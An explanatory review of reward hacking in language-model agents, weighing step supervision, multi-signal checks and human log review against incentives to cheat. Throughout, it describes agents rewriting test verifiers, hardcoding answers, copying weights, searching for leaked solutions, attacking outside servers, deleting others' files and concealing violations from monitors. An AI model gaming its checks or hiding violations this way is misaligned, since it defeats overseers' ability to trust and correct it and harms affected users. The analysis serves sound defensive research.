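# Step supervision, multiple evidence sources and human log review as defences against reward hacking

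## Reward hacking in agents and the three defences

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. In early cases, a program playing a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect power-ups and never finished the race, and a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that the person judging it believed it had grasped it. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) traces the problem from such accidents to the language-model agents of 2026, some of which search for leaked answers or tamper with the software that grades them.

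An agent here is a language model that acts as well as writes. It runs commands, edits files and searches the web over many steps, often with nobody watching. Developers have three common ways to check how an agent earned its reward. They can score the intermediate steps, require several sources of evidence for success, or have people read the record of what the agent did. None of these checks removes the loophole that let the agent earn reward by cheating.

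### Training by trial and score

In reinforcement learning, developers set a task, the model attempts it, usually many times in a batch, and a scoring program gives each attempt a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the actions in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. Researchers call the model in this role the policy because mathematically it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything so far.

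Write τ for one attempt and R(τ) for its reward. Training looks for the model parameters θ that make the average reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], as large as possible. In the simplest version of the algorithm, each attempt shifts the parameters in the direction

(R(τ) − b) · Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | hₜ)

where aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything that came before it, πθ is the policy and b is the average reward of comparable attempts. The sum points towards making every action in the attempt more probable. The bracket sets how far to go in that direction, or in the opposite one if the attempt scored below average. It has the same value for every step, so when an attempt scores well the algorithm reinforces each action in it, whether that action solved the problem, wasted time or fooled the scorer.

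A trajectory is the full record of an attempt. It includes the instructions, the reasoning the model writes before acting (its chain of thought), the actions, and the result of each action. The tool log is the part of the trajectory that lists the tool calls (commands, searches, file edits) and their output. Software around the model writes this log, and it can differ from the model's own account of what happened in its reasoning.

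R is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Rogero's examples are user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected answer. Nobody has a general formula for whether a program is correct, so designers settle for a list of tests, and training rewards passing the tests, even when the program is wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, says developers must design training tasks so that models do not converge on unintended solutions.

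Reward hacking can also arise without reinforcement training. Rogero applies the term to image classifiers that were trained on labelled chest scans and learned to recognise hospitals with many pneumonia cases instead of pneumonia itself. But reinforcement training does seem to make reward hacking worse. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two sibling models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on identical tasks and found a substantially higher hacking rate in R1-Zero, which had gone through heavy reinforcement training. Because the comparison covers only one pair of models, it establishes little more than an association.

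### How o3 sped up a training script

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to speed up a slow script that fine-tunes a language model (continues its training on new data). BlueDot Impact, which published a replication, gives the rules. The score was the logarithm of the script's running time in seconds, so lower was better. A score counted only if the weights of the resulting model (the numbers that training adjusts) differed from those of a reference model by a total of less than 5.3. The agent could change anything in its solution folder but could not download new software.

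The designers wanted faster training, but their rule scored only the time taken and the finished weights, not where the weights came from. A script that copies suitable weights into place without training satisfies both conditions. It also scores far better than any honest solution, because the logarithm of the time keeps falling as the time approaches zero.

o3 found this gap reliably. In the replication it attempted the task ten times, and an automated judge that read the transcripts marked all ten attempts as violations. The model's own messages leave little room for an innocent reading: one of them ran "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". METR had also tried to talk the model out of it. Rogero reprints the results, in which the hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 70% with a request not to reward hack. A request to use only methods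 that the task's designer would have intended brought 95%. The replicator suspected that the model had simply misunderstood the task, which is a fair thing to suspect of an instruction that lets the agent modify anything in a folder. It is harder to suspect in other METR runs from that year, where frontier models modified the test or scoring code itself.

### A program to repair

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to fix a program that computes invoices but gets some discounts wrong. The program comes with forty tests, and a function named "verify" runs them and returns true if they all pass. The reward is 1 if verify returns true at the end of the attempt and 0 otherwise. The agent needs to edit files to fix the program, so it can edit every file in the project, including the one that contains verify.

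| Step | Honest repair | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests: 3 of 40 fail | Runs the tests: 3 of 40 fail |
| 2 | Reads the discount code | Reads the discount code |
| 3 | Corrects the calculation | Opens the file that contains verify |
| 4 | Runs the tests: all pass | Rewrites verify so that it always returns true |
| 5 | Verify returns true: reward 1 | Verify returns true: reward 1 |

Both attempts earn the same reward, so training reinforces rewriting `verify` as strongly as correcting the discount. If the bug is hard, attempts to fix it often fail while the hack always succeeds, so over many rounds the model learns to use the hack instead.

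The case is invented but plausible. Rogero quotes reasoning from OpenAI models during training that includes the sentence "We can circumvent verify to always return true." Long before language models, an evolutionary bug-fixing program named GenProg deleted the file of expected answers that a test compared its output with. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark of 154 hard programming problems, each placed in an environment where an agent can edit the test files.

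Their agents can also cheat less obviously, by hardcoding. In the invoice program, an agent would add code that recognises the inputs of the three failing tests and prints the expected totals. All forty tests would then pass without any change to Verify, but every other customer with a discount would still get a wrong invoice.

### Three checks on the repair

Step supervision scores each step of an attempt rather than the end result. The scores come from a person or, more often, from a process reward model, a second model trained to rate single steps of a solution. This should catch attempts that reach the right result by a wrong route. Step 4 of the hack, rewriting verify, does nothing for the discount calculation, so it should score badly even though the attempt ends in success. The algorithm can then discourage the rewriting without discouraging the sensible reading of code that came before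 it.

With several sources of evidence, the agent earns the reward only when different signs of success agree. For the invoice program, the developer might add tests that the agent never sees, a comparison of the test files before and after the attempt, and a language model that reads the changed code and judges whether it fixes the bug. The file comparison catches an agent that rewrites verify. It misses one that hardcodes three answers, but the hidden tests catch that. The defence is meant for hacks that fool one check, and it is less useful when the checks fail together. Gabor and colleagues used these three checks to detect hacks and compared them with human review. The language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only minimally. However, the study tested only detection and did not train any model against the checks.

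In human log review, a person reads the agent's tool log. The reviewer sees that the agent wrote to the file containing verify, and withholds the reward or reports the loophole. Someone who has never met this hack can still see that the edit has nothing to do with discounts, so this is the check that developers hope will catch hacks nobody foresaw. Because logs are long, in practice a monitor, a model that reads trajectories and estimates whether they contain a hack, often reads them first and passes the suspicious ones to the reviewer.

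All three defences can also flag honest work as reward hacking. For example, a good engineer would change a test that is out of date, but a process reward model, a file comparison or a hurried reviewer may treat that edit as tampering. A check's false positive rate is the share of honest trajectories it flags. When training uses the check's verdicts, these errors teach the agent to avoid legitimate steps.

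### Closing the loophole instead

The obvious defence against this hack is to put verify where the agent cannot access it. The developer can keep the tests on another machine, copy only the repaired invoice code there when the agent has finished, and run a clean version of verify. Hard fixes like these remove the exploit, whereas a check tries to detect its use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, argue that benchmarks for agents must be secure by design, and they use past incidents to identify eight recurring flaw patterns and produce a checklist for designers. Thaman found that hardening the test environment lowered hacking rates. When a hard fix is available, there is little reason to prefer a check, so a developer should stop the agent from editing verify before hiring log reviewers.

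Hard fixes have limits, however, because a designer can close only the loopholes that someone has thought of, and agents look for others. When Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, the Chinese model family's agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in search of test answers.

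Some openings for reward hacking can't be closed because the task requires them. The grader must run the code that the agent submits, and METR (2026) observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol packing exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Moving verify to another machine also doesn't prevent hardcoding, because the agent can write the answers in the file it has to edit.

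Many tasks also have no exact test to protect. Whether a literature review is fair or a conversation helpful is a matter of judgement, so the reward has to come from a person or from a model that imitates one. The only remaining option is to look more closely at how the agent produced its answer. Developers therefore keep the softer checks even after hardening everything they can, because some loopholes are unknown and many tasks can't be tested exactly.

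### How often current models hack

The broadest recent count comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, each variant runs five times, and cheating includes crossing a boundary as well as tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

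| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

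The confidence intervals are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of neighbouring models is unreliable. However, sampling error of that size does not explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

Low cheating rates on these scenarios do not carry over to others. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five broke the rules at least once. A Chinese-language account, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The models searched the internet for ready-made solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise, or probed the evaluation software for answers. Rogero relays a far higher figure from the coding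 company Cursor, where an auditor model reviewed 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a popular programming benchmark and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

Much of this variation comes from the test conditions. METR found a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software, but warns that prompts can influence the rates it observes. Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to hack on harder versions of them. Teammates also influence whether agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents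 that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

These rates also depend on a person or program noticing the hack. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that detection usually relies on human inspection or language-model judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can record with certainty whether an agent used one. The resulting count is reliable for the planted loopholes but doesn't show how many others an agent found.

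## Why a rewarded check becomes a target

When a check flags attempts as cheating, developers usually lower the reward for those attempts, drop them from the training data, or release the version of the model with the fewest flags. Each of these choices favours behaviour that passes the check, whether or not it is honest. This danger is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the law's modern wording to 1996 and the idea to earlier work, including a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart.

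The adage gives no conditions. For a check on reward hacking, four premises supply them:

1. The check influences which behaviour training reinforces or developers select.
2. Some bad behaviour passes the check.
3. The search, whether by training, by selection or by the agent itself, can reach that behaviour.
4. That behaviour pays better than honest work.

If all four hold, optimisation pressure moves the model towards hacks that pass the check. The argument fails if a developer can make any one of the four false, so the strongest objection to each is worth considering.

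### How pressure reaches a check

A check most directly becomes a target when the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every flagged attempt. The training algorithm receives only the resulting number. The forum essay *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* points out that the algorithm therefore cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may stop detecting hacks later as a result.

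Filtering out flagged attempts favours hacks that the check misses, even without a penalty. In the invoice program example, suppose that of 100 attempts, 90 are honest, nine rewrite verify and one hardcodes the answers. Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. A file comparison catches all nine rewrites but misses the hardcoding. The developer trains only on attempts that pass the tests without a flag, which leaves 27 honest repairs and one hardcoded one. Hardcoding has risen from 1% of the attempts to 3.6% of the training data. If the model learns to reproduce that mix and honest work still succeeds 30% of the time, the ratio of hardcoded to honest attempts grows by a factor of 3.3 each round, and hardcoded attempts are the majority after four rounds.

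A developer can also leave the model alone and pick among its answers. In best-of-n sampling the model writes n answers and a scorer picks the highest. The usual measure of how far this moves the output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The distance grows slowly, by about 0.7 with each doubling of n, but even modest values bring out rare behaviour. If one answer in a hundred contains a hack that the scorer ranks above everything else, the best of 100 answers will contain it 63% of the time.

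Choosing between finished models applies the same selection to whole models. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), an evolutionary biologist's analysis of safety penalties, cites Meta's private tests of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. Users of that site vote between models' answers. A laboratory that releases the candidate with the fewest monitor flags is using the monitor to select models, even if no flag ever changed a reward.

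The last route requires no action by a developer, because an agent that expects a check can look for ways round it while working on its task. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) describes this in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Many of the OpenAI agents had already obtained the answers they wanted by unauthorised means, but they continued the attacks because they expected, from what they had read about the benchmark, a test of whether they had used the intended method, and they wanted to defeat it. OpenAI's grader ran no such test, so the pressure came entirely from the agents' own planning.

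A developer can try to keep a check from becoming a target by leaving it out of training, as OpenAI does with its misalignment monitors. According to Hochberg, flagged samples keep their rewards and stay in training because the company fears selecting for concealment. This keeps the monitor informative, but the hack still earns its full reward, so training continues to reinforce it. In practice, monitors still affect training indirectly, because developers fix the loopholes they detect and the ones that remain are those they miss.

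A held-out monitor is more useful beside one that does affect the reward. Hochberg proposes comparing the two. If the training monitor detects concealed cheating with probability d, the held-out monitor detects it with a higher probability d′, and a share κ of attempts contains it, the held-out monitor should flag a larger share of attempts by

(d′ − d) · κ

With d = 0.1, d′ = 0.6 and concealed cheating in a fifth of attempts, the gap is ten percentage points. The gap is zero if training has removed the cheating, but also if the tricks that fool the training monitor fool the other one equally well, so agreement between the monitors is weak evidence of honesty. The comparison also assumes that both monitors make the same errors on honest work and on open cheating.

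### Whether a check can leave nothing to exploit

Rewarding an agent for passing a check would be harmless if no bad behaviour passed it. For some tasks, developers can come close to such a check. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes training tasks in which the reward depends on recorded effects, such as the opening of a protected file or a network request that carries a secret. The reward never depends on the text of a command, which an agent can reword, or on the transcript, which the agent writes. Software signs each command before the command takes effect, and stores the record on a network the agent cannot reach. Every task comes with honest solutions that must score 1 and scripted cheats that must score 0.

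This demanding standard would stop the rewriting of verify. But a designer wrote the scripted cheats, so a perfect result on them puts no upper limit on how often other cheats would succeed. The method also needs a task where success and violations leave definite traces.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes any evaluator as a compression because it maps many different behaviours to one score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore receive the same score. The survey calls a reward misspecified whenever it does not rank outcomes in the order its designers would.

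"Hacking" is a slightly misleading word, because the training algorithm's search has worked correctly. It has found behaviour that scores highly on the reward function the developers wrote, but that the developers don't want. A monitor has the same problem once its verdict counts towards the reward. The reward is then the test suite plus the monitor, and this new function can also give high scores to unwanted behaviour. To specify it correctly, the developers would have to know in advance every behaviour they would object to.

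The logic is sound, but it applies in the limit of unlimited search, and a real system may be far from that limit. Many failures also have a much simpler cause than a lack of information about what people want. Almost any language-model judge would have classed an attack on another company as a violation, but OpenAI's grader did not check for one.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the intuition into a theorem. Write J₁(π) for the average reward of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its average under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

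J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy score while making the true result worse, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

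That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans it 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. Their proxy scores are 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. This is the more relevant case because training adjusts probabilities a little at a time.

The theorem generalises the example. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum,

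J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) measures how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with less weight on later steps. Each reward function is therefore a straight slope over the space of these frequencies. If two slopes point in different directions and the policy can move a little in every direction, some small step goes up one slope and down the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any set of policies with that much room, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them treats every policy alike. A test suite plus a check is still a single proxy, so adding the check escapes the theorem only if it makes the ranking exactly right.

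The impossibility result's implications for real training are less clear. The result covers sets of policies with volume in every direction, and a neural network with a fixed number of weights can represent only some of the policies in such a set. On a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, as long as the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that condition to correct the original theorem. But knowing that such a proxy exists is little help to a developer who has to find it.

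The definition is also strict, since a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never come near either of them. Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. That seems too lenient for a defence against cheating, because an agent that hardcodes a few answers and otherwise improves would not count as hacking. The theorem makes it very likely that some bad behaviour is rewarded, but it doesn't establish whether training will find that behaviour.

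### Hacks the model never tries

Training can reinforce only what the model does at least once. If a hack would occur in one attempt out of 100,000, a run of 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of containing it. Limited exploration is therefore a serious objection, and developers often limit it on purpose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

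E[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and λ sets the price of moving away from it.

How well this works depends sharply on λ. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales. If a hack scores one point more than an honest answer, its probability relative to that answer grows by a factor of e^(1/λ). Suppose the hack began a million times less likely. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the hack is still about 45 times less likely than the honest answer. With λ = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the hack becomes about 485 times more likely.

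Rarity alone delays a concealed hack less than one might expect. In Hochberg's model of training, the time a concealed hack needs to overtake an open one grows with the logarithm of their initial ratio, so starting a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed delay. Unlike random mutation in biology, training pushes behaviour towards higher reward, so it can produce new evasions as well as select existing ones. But in simulations closer to actual training algorithms, concealed cheating that was very rare at the start did not always spread before the run ended.

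Some experimental evidence points against relying on limited exploration. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compared models before and after training on tasks where violations could increase reward. Training amplified violations that the original model already committed, and on some tasks violations appeared where the original model had shown none. These may have been rare behaviours that training amplified rather than new ones, because the reported rates rest on 48 attempts per context, and zero in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The difference hardly matters to a developer, since a test of that size before training would have found nothing in either case.

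Current agents also do much of the exploring themselves. A model that already knows how software tests can fail does not have to discover by chance that it can cheat. A third of Vaid's agents, for example, cheated in their first round, with no training on the task.

### When honest work pays better

A hack that the model can reach still has to be worth it. Suppose that honest work succeeds with probability p and earns 1 when it does. A hack always satisfies the outcome test and earns 1 if the check misses it. The check detects it with probability d, and then the attempt scores −c. On average the hack earns

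(1 − d) · 1 − d · c = 1 − d(1 + c)

and honest work earns p. Hacking pays when the first exceeds the second, that is, when

d < (1 − p)/(1 + c)

With p = 0.3 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.7/2 = 0.35, so hacking is still the better choice if the check catches fewer than 35% of hacks. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Chance of honest success | Flag only cancels the reward (c = 0) | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 |
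|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (impossible task) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The best objection to the argument, in the bottom row, is that even a poor check removes the incentive to cheat if the honest route is easy. Hochberg reaches the same conclusion in a more detailed model, where a penalty restores honest effort on tasks that the agent is confident it can solve. But the confidence required can be high. In one worked example, with illustrative numbers, concealed cheating becomes the better strategy as soon as the agent puts the chance that the task is impossible above 8%.

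Developers cannot train only on easy tasks, either. If every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the average, so (R − b) in the update is zero and the model learns nothing. Training therefore concentrates on tasks that the model sometimes fails, where the threshold is higher.

The top row describes what happened in July. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their shared message board. Gans and Holden observe that a failed attempt earned nothing and that the worst sanction the agents expected was disqualification, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than stopping. The threshold for this case in the table is 1.00, so only certain detection removes the advantage of cheating.

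One defence is to reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. A hack then has to earn more than that reward, rather than more than zero, to be worthwhile. OpenAI has announced rewards of this kind. They create another check that an agent can exploit by reporting a hard task as impossible, so someone must verify a sample of the reports.

Raising the penalty c lowers the threshold towards zero. Gans and Holden show that rare random audits with large enough sanctions can deter every type of agent, if evidence of the violation survives efforts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance which attempts will be audited. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than the hack is worth, no penalty is large enough, because d is then zero and multiplying it by any c gives zero.

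False positives set another limit. If the check also flags a share f of honest attempts and gives them the same penalty, honest work earns only p − f(p + c), and the threshold becomes

d < (1 − p + f(p + c))/(1 + c)

For p = 0.3, c = 1 and f = 0.1, the required detection rate rises from 0.35 to 0.415. As the penalty c grows, the required rate approaches not zero but f, the rate at which the check flags honest work. The check must flag hacks more often than it flags honest work, however severe the penalty.

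The training algorithm can also weaken large penalties. GRPO, a popular method, compares a group of attempts at the same task and divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the scores. *TAP* (2026) points out that a very large penalty increases the spread along with the distance, so its size cancels out. In a group of eight with one flagged attempt, that attempt's standardised score approaches −2.6 as the penalty grows. The penalty has no effect on groups in which the check flags nothing.

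### How a 90% detection rate can fail

The argument so far treats d as one number, but a check may catch some kinds of hack every time and others never. Of the 100 attempts at the invoice program, nine rewrite verify and one hardcodes. The file comparison catches the first kind and misses the second, so its average detection rate is 90%. That is far above the threshold of 35%, so cheating should not raise the expected reward, according to the inequality.

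The average hack earns less than honest work, which earns 0.3. Rewriting `verify` earns −1, but hardcoding earns 1 every time, and training responds to each behaviour's reward separately. The next table follows a simple model of training in which each behaviour's share is multiplied by e^(its average reward) each round, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Round | Honest | Rewrites verify (always caught) | Hardcodes (never caught) | All cheating |
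|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

After two rounds, the penalty has partly worked. Total cheating has halved, but flags have dropped by more than nine-tenths, so the improvement looks larger than it is. Flags then keep falling while cheating rises, and by round ten almost every attempt is a hack that the check never detects. The check's 90% figure applied to the original mixture of hacks, which training has since replaced.

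The detection rate that matters is therefore the one for the most profitable hack available to the model. If hiding a hack takes effort, some hidden hacks will not be worthwhile, but in this example hardcoding takes no extra effort. The calculation also holds the honest success rate, p, at 30%, whereas a real model gets better at the task as it trains. If p reached 0.95 early enough, hardcoding would have little advantage and would spread slowly.

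Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies this kind of incentive analysis to agents like those in the July attack. The agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. When violations increase reward even after penalties, Baum argues, training favours treating the safety rules as obstacles to get round instead of evidence of what the developers intended. Training can also favour motivated reasoning, even if the reward never evaluates the reasoning directly. Separate alignment training may not help, because a model that can distinguish it from mission training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training.

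Baum's most important claim is that in such a system more training can make an agent less safe, by making it better at evading the monitor. Better monitors help, but the agent can learn to evade those too, so they have to keep improving. The claim rests on an argument about incentives, not an experiment, and is strongest where its central condition holds. If a monitor raised d above the threshold for every hack within reach, compliance would be the better choice by the same arithmetic, and more training would reinforce it. Baum and a defender of monitoring could agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether anyone can know that the list of reachable hacks is complete.

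More checking can also make the remaining hacks harder to detect. In Gans and Holden's model, stronger audits deter some agents, but those that continue to violate put more effort into concealment. The chance of catching a remaining violator can therefore fall as auditing increases. If detections fall, the developer cannot tell from that alone whether there is less hacking or whether it is better hidden.

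These models use assumed payoffs, and Hochberg warns that nobody has measured in real language-model training the detection probabilities and costs they require. In the published training runs that Hochberg reanalysed, the most severe failures on withheld tests were less frequent at higher penalties, so those runs do not show penalties making matters worse. The results of training on a check's verdicts come later, under "Training on the hacks a check catches".

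### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

The classic measurements of how a score diverges from what it is meant to measure predate current agents. Gao and colleagues studied how far a language model can be optimised against a learned scorer before quality suffers. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

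The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With x for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

best-of-n: R(x) = x(α − βx)

reinforcement learning: R(x) = x(α − β log x)

where α reflects the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at x = α/2β. At twice that x, or four times the KL divergence, the gain has vanished and the gold score is back where it started. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still predicted well.

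Larger proxy models and more training data delayed the decline. A larger policy did not bring it on sooner, although the study compared only two sizes. A KL penalty like the one described above only stopped the process earlier. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it.

If the proxy's errors were only random, true quality would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy suggests. When the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, about half of any apparent gain is real. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must grow as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that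 had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned to apologise persistently, until the training run collapsed.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same inverted U in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. But the 2022 experiment used a model in place of people, with proxies from the same model family, so its exact curves may not carry over to human judgement. Gao and colleagues also left out deliberate manipulation of the scorer, because their models were too weak for it, and cautioned that their formulas might break down once models became capable of it. The agents of 2026 are capable of it, so for them the curves describe only the milder problem of a learned scorer that fails under optimization even without deliberate manipulation.

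## Scoring each step with a learned model

A process reward model scores every step of an answer, unlike the reward models in the 2022 experiment, which scored whole answers. It can defend against reward hacking only if its scores stay accurate while a policy is trained to raise them. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer against the known one, so researchers can see when step scores rise while answers get worse.

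### Training a step model

For each step t of a solution, a process reward model reads the problem and the solution so far and outputs rₜ, the probability that step t is correct. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, set out the usual training method. A person marks the first wrong step, j, and training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise

log r₁ + … + log rⱼ₋₁ + log(1 − rⱼ)

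This sum is largest when the model rates the steps before the error as correct and the error itself as incorrect. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is often unclear what makes a step correct when it builds on a mistake. Suppose a solution first goes wrong at step 3, and the model gives the first three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 of being correct. The model then gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.49, that the first error is at step 3, and training raises that probability.

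Human labels are expensive. PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023, holds about 800,000 step labels but covers only 12,000 problems. So many developers compute labels automatically. They have a model finish the solution many times from a given step, then label the step with the share of completions that reach the right answer. This label measures how promising the step is, which can differ from whether it is right.

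Step labels computed from the outcome inherit any loophole in the outcome. Suppose a developer computed labels this way for the invoice program. Rewriting `verify` would get a label of 1, because every continuation after it earns the reward. Reading the discount code would get 0.3, because an honest repair from that point succeeds 30% of the time. The step model would learn to rate the hack above the honest work. A step model can catch this hack only if a person or some independent judge has labelled the steps.

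### From choosing answers to training on scores

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made step supervision prominent in 2023. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes a test in which a language model wrote many solutions to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a reward model picked the solution it ranked highest. A reward model trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers, and the gap widened as the number of solutions increased.

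OpenAI also argued that the method was safer, because it reinforces reasoning that people have approved. Safety measures often reduce performance, but here the safer method performed better. OpenAI cautioned that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics.

In that comparison, the step model only chose among finished solutions. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers moves the output by a KL divergence of 5.9, as calculated earlier, and the growing lead is good evidence that the step model withstood that much optimization pressure. Training against the scores can move a policy much further, because the policy learns which kinds of step score well and produces more of them.

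To train on step scores, developers change the update rule. In the version given earlier, every action in an attempt shares one factor, (R − b). With step scores, each step gets its own factor, usually based on the sum of the scores from that step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

A step then earns credit for both its own quality and what it leads to. Developers can also combine the scores in other ways, such as taking their mean, product or minimum. Each choice rewards something the designers did not intend.

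### How combining the scores creates an exploit

Suppose the honest repair of the invoice program takes four steps and a step model gives each of them 0.9. Another agent takes ten trivial steps, listing folders and reopening files, which score 0.95 each because nothing is wrong with them. It then rewrites `verify`, and that step scores 0.2. The step model has rated every step correctly.

| Attempt | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
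|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: four steps at 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.900 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Ten trivial steps at 0.95, one bad step at 0.2 | 9.7 | 0.882 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Twenty trivial steps at 0.95, one bad step at 0.2 | 19.2 | 0.914 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
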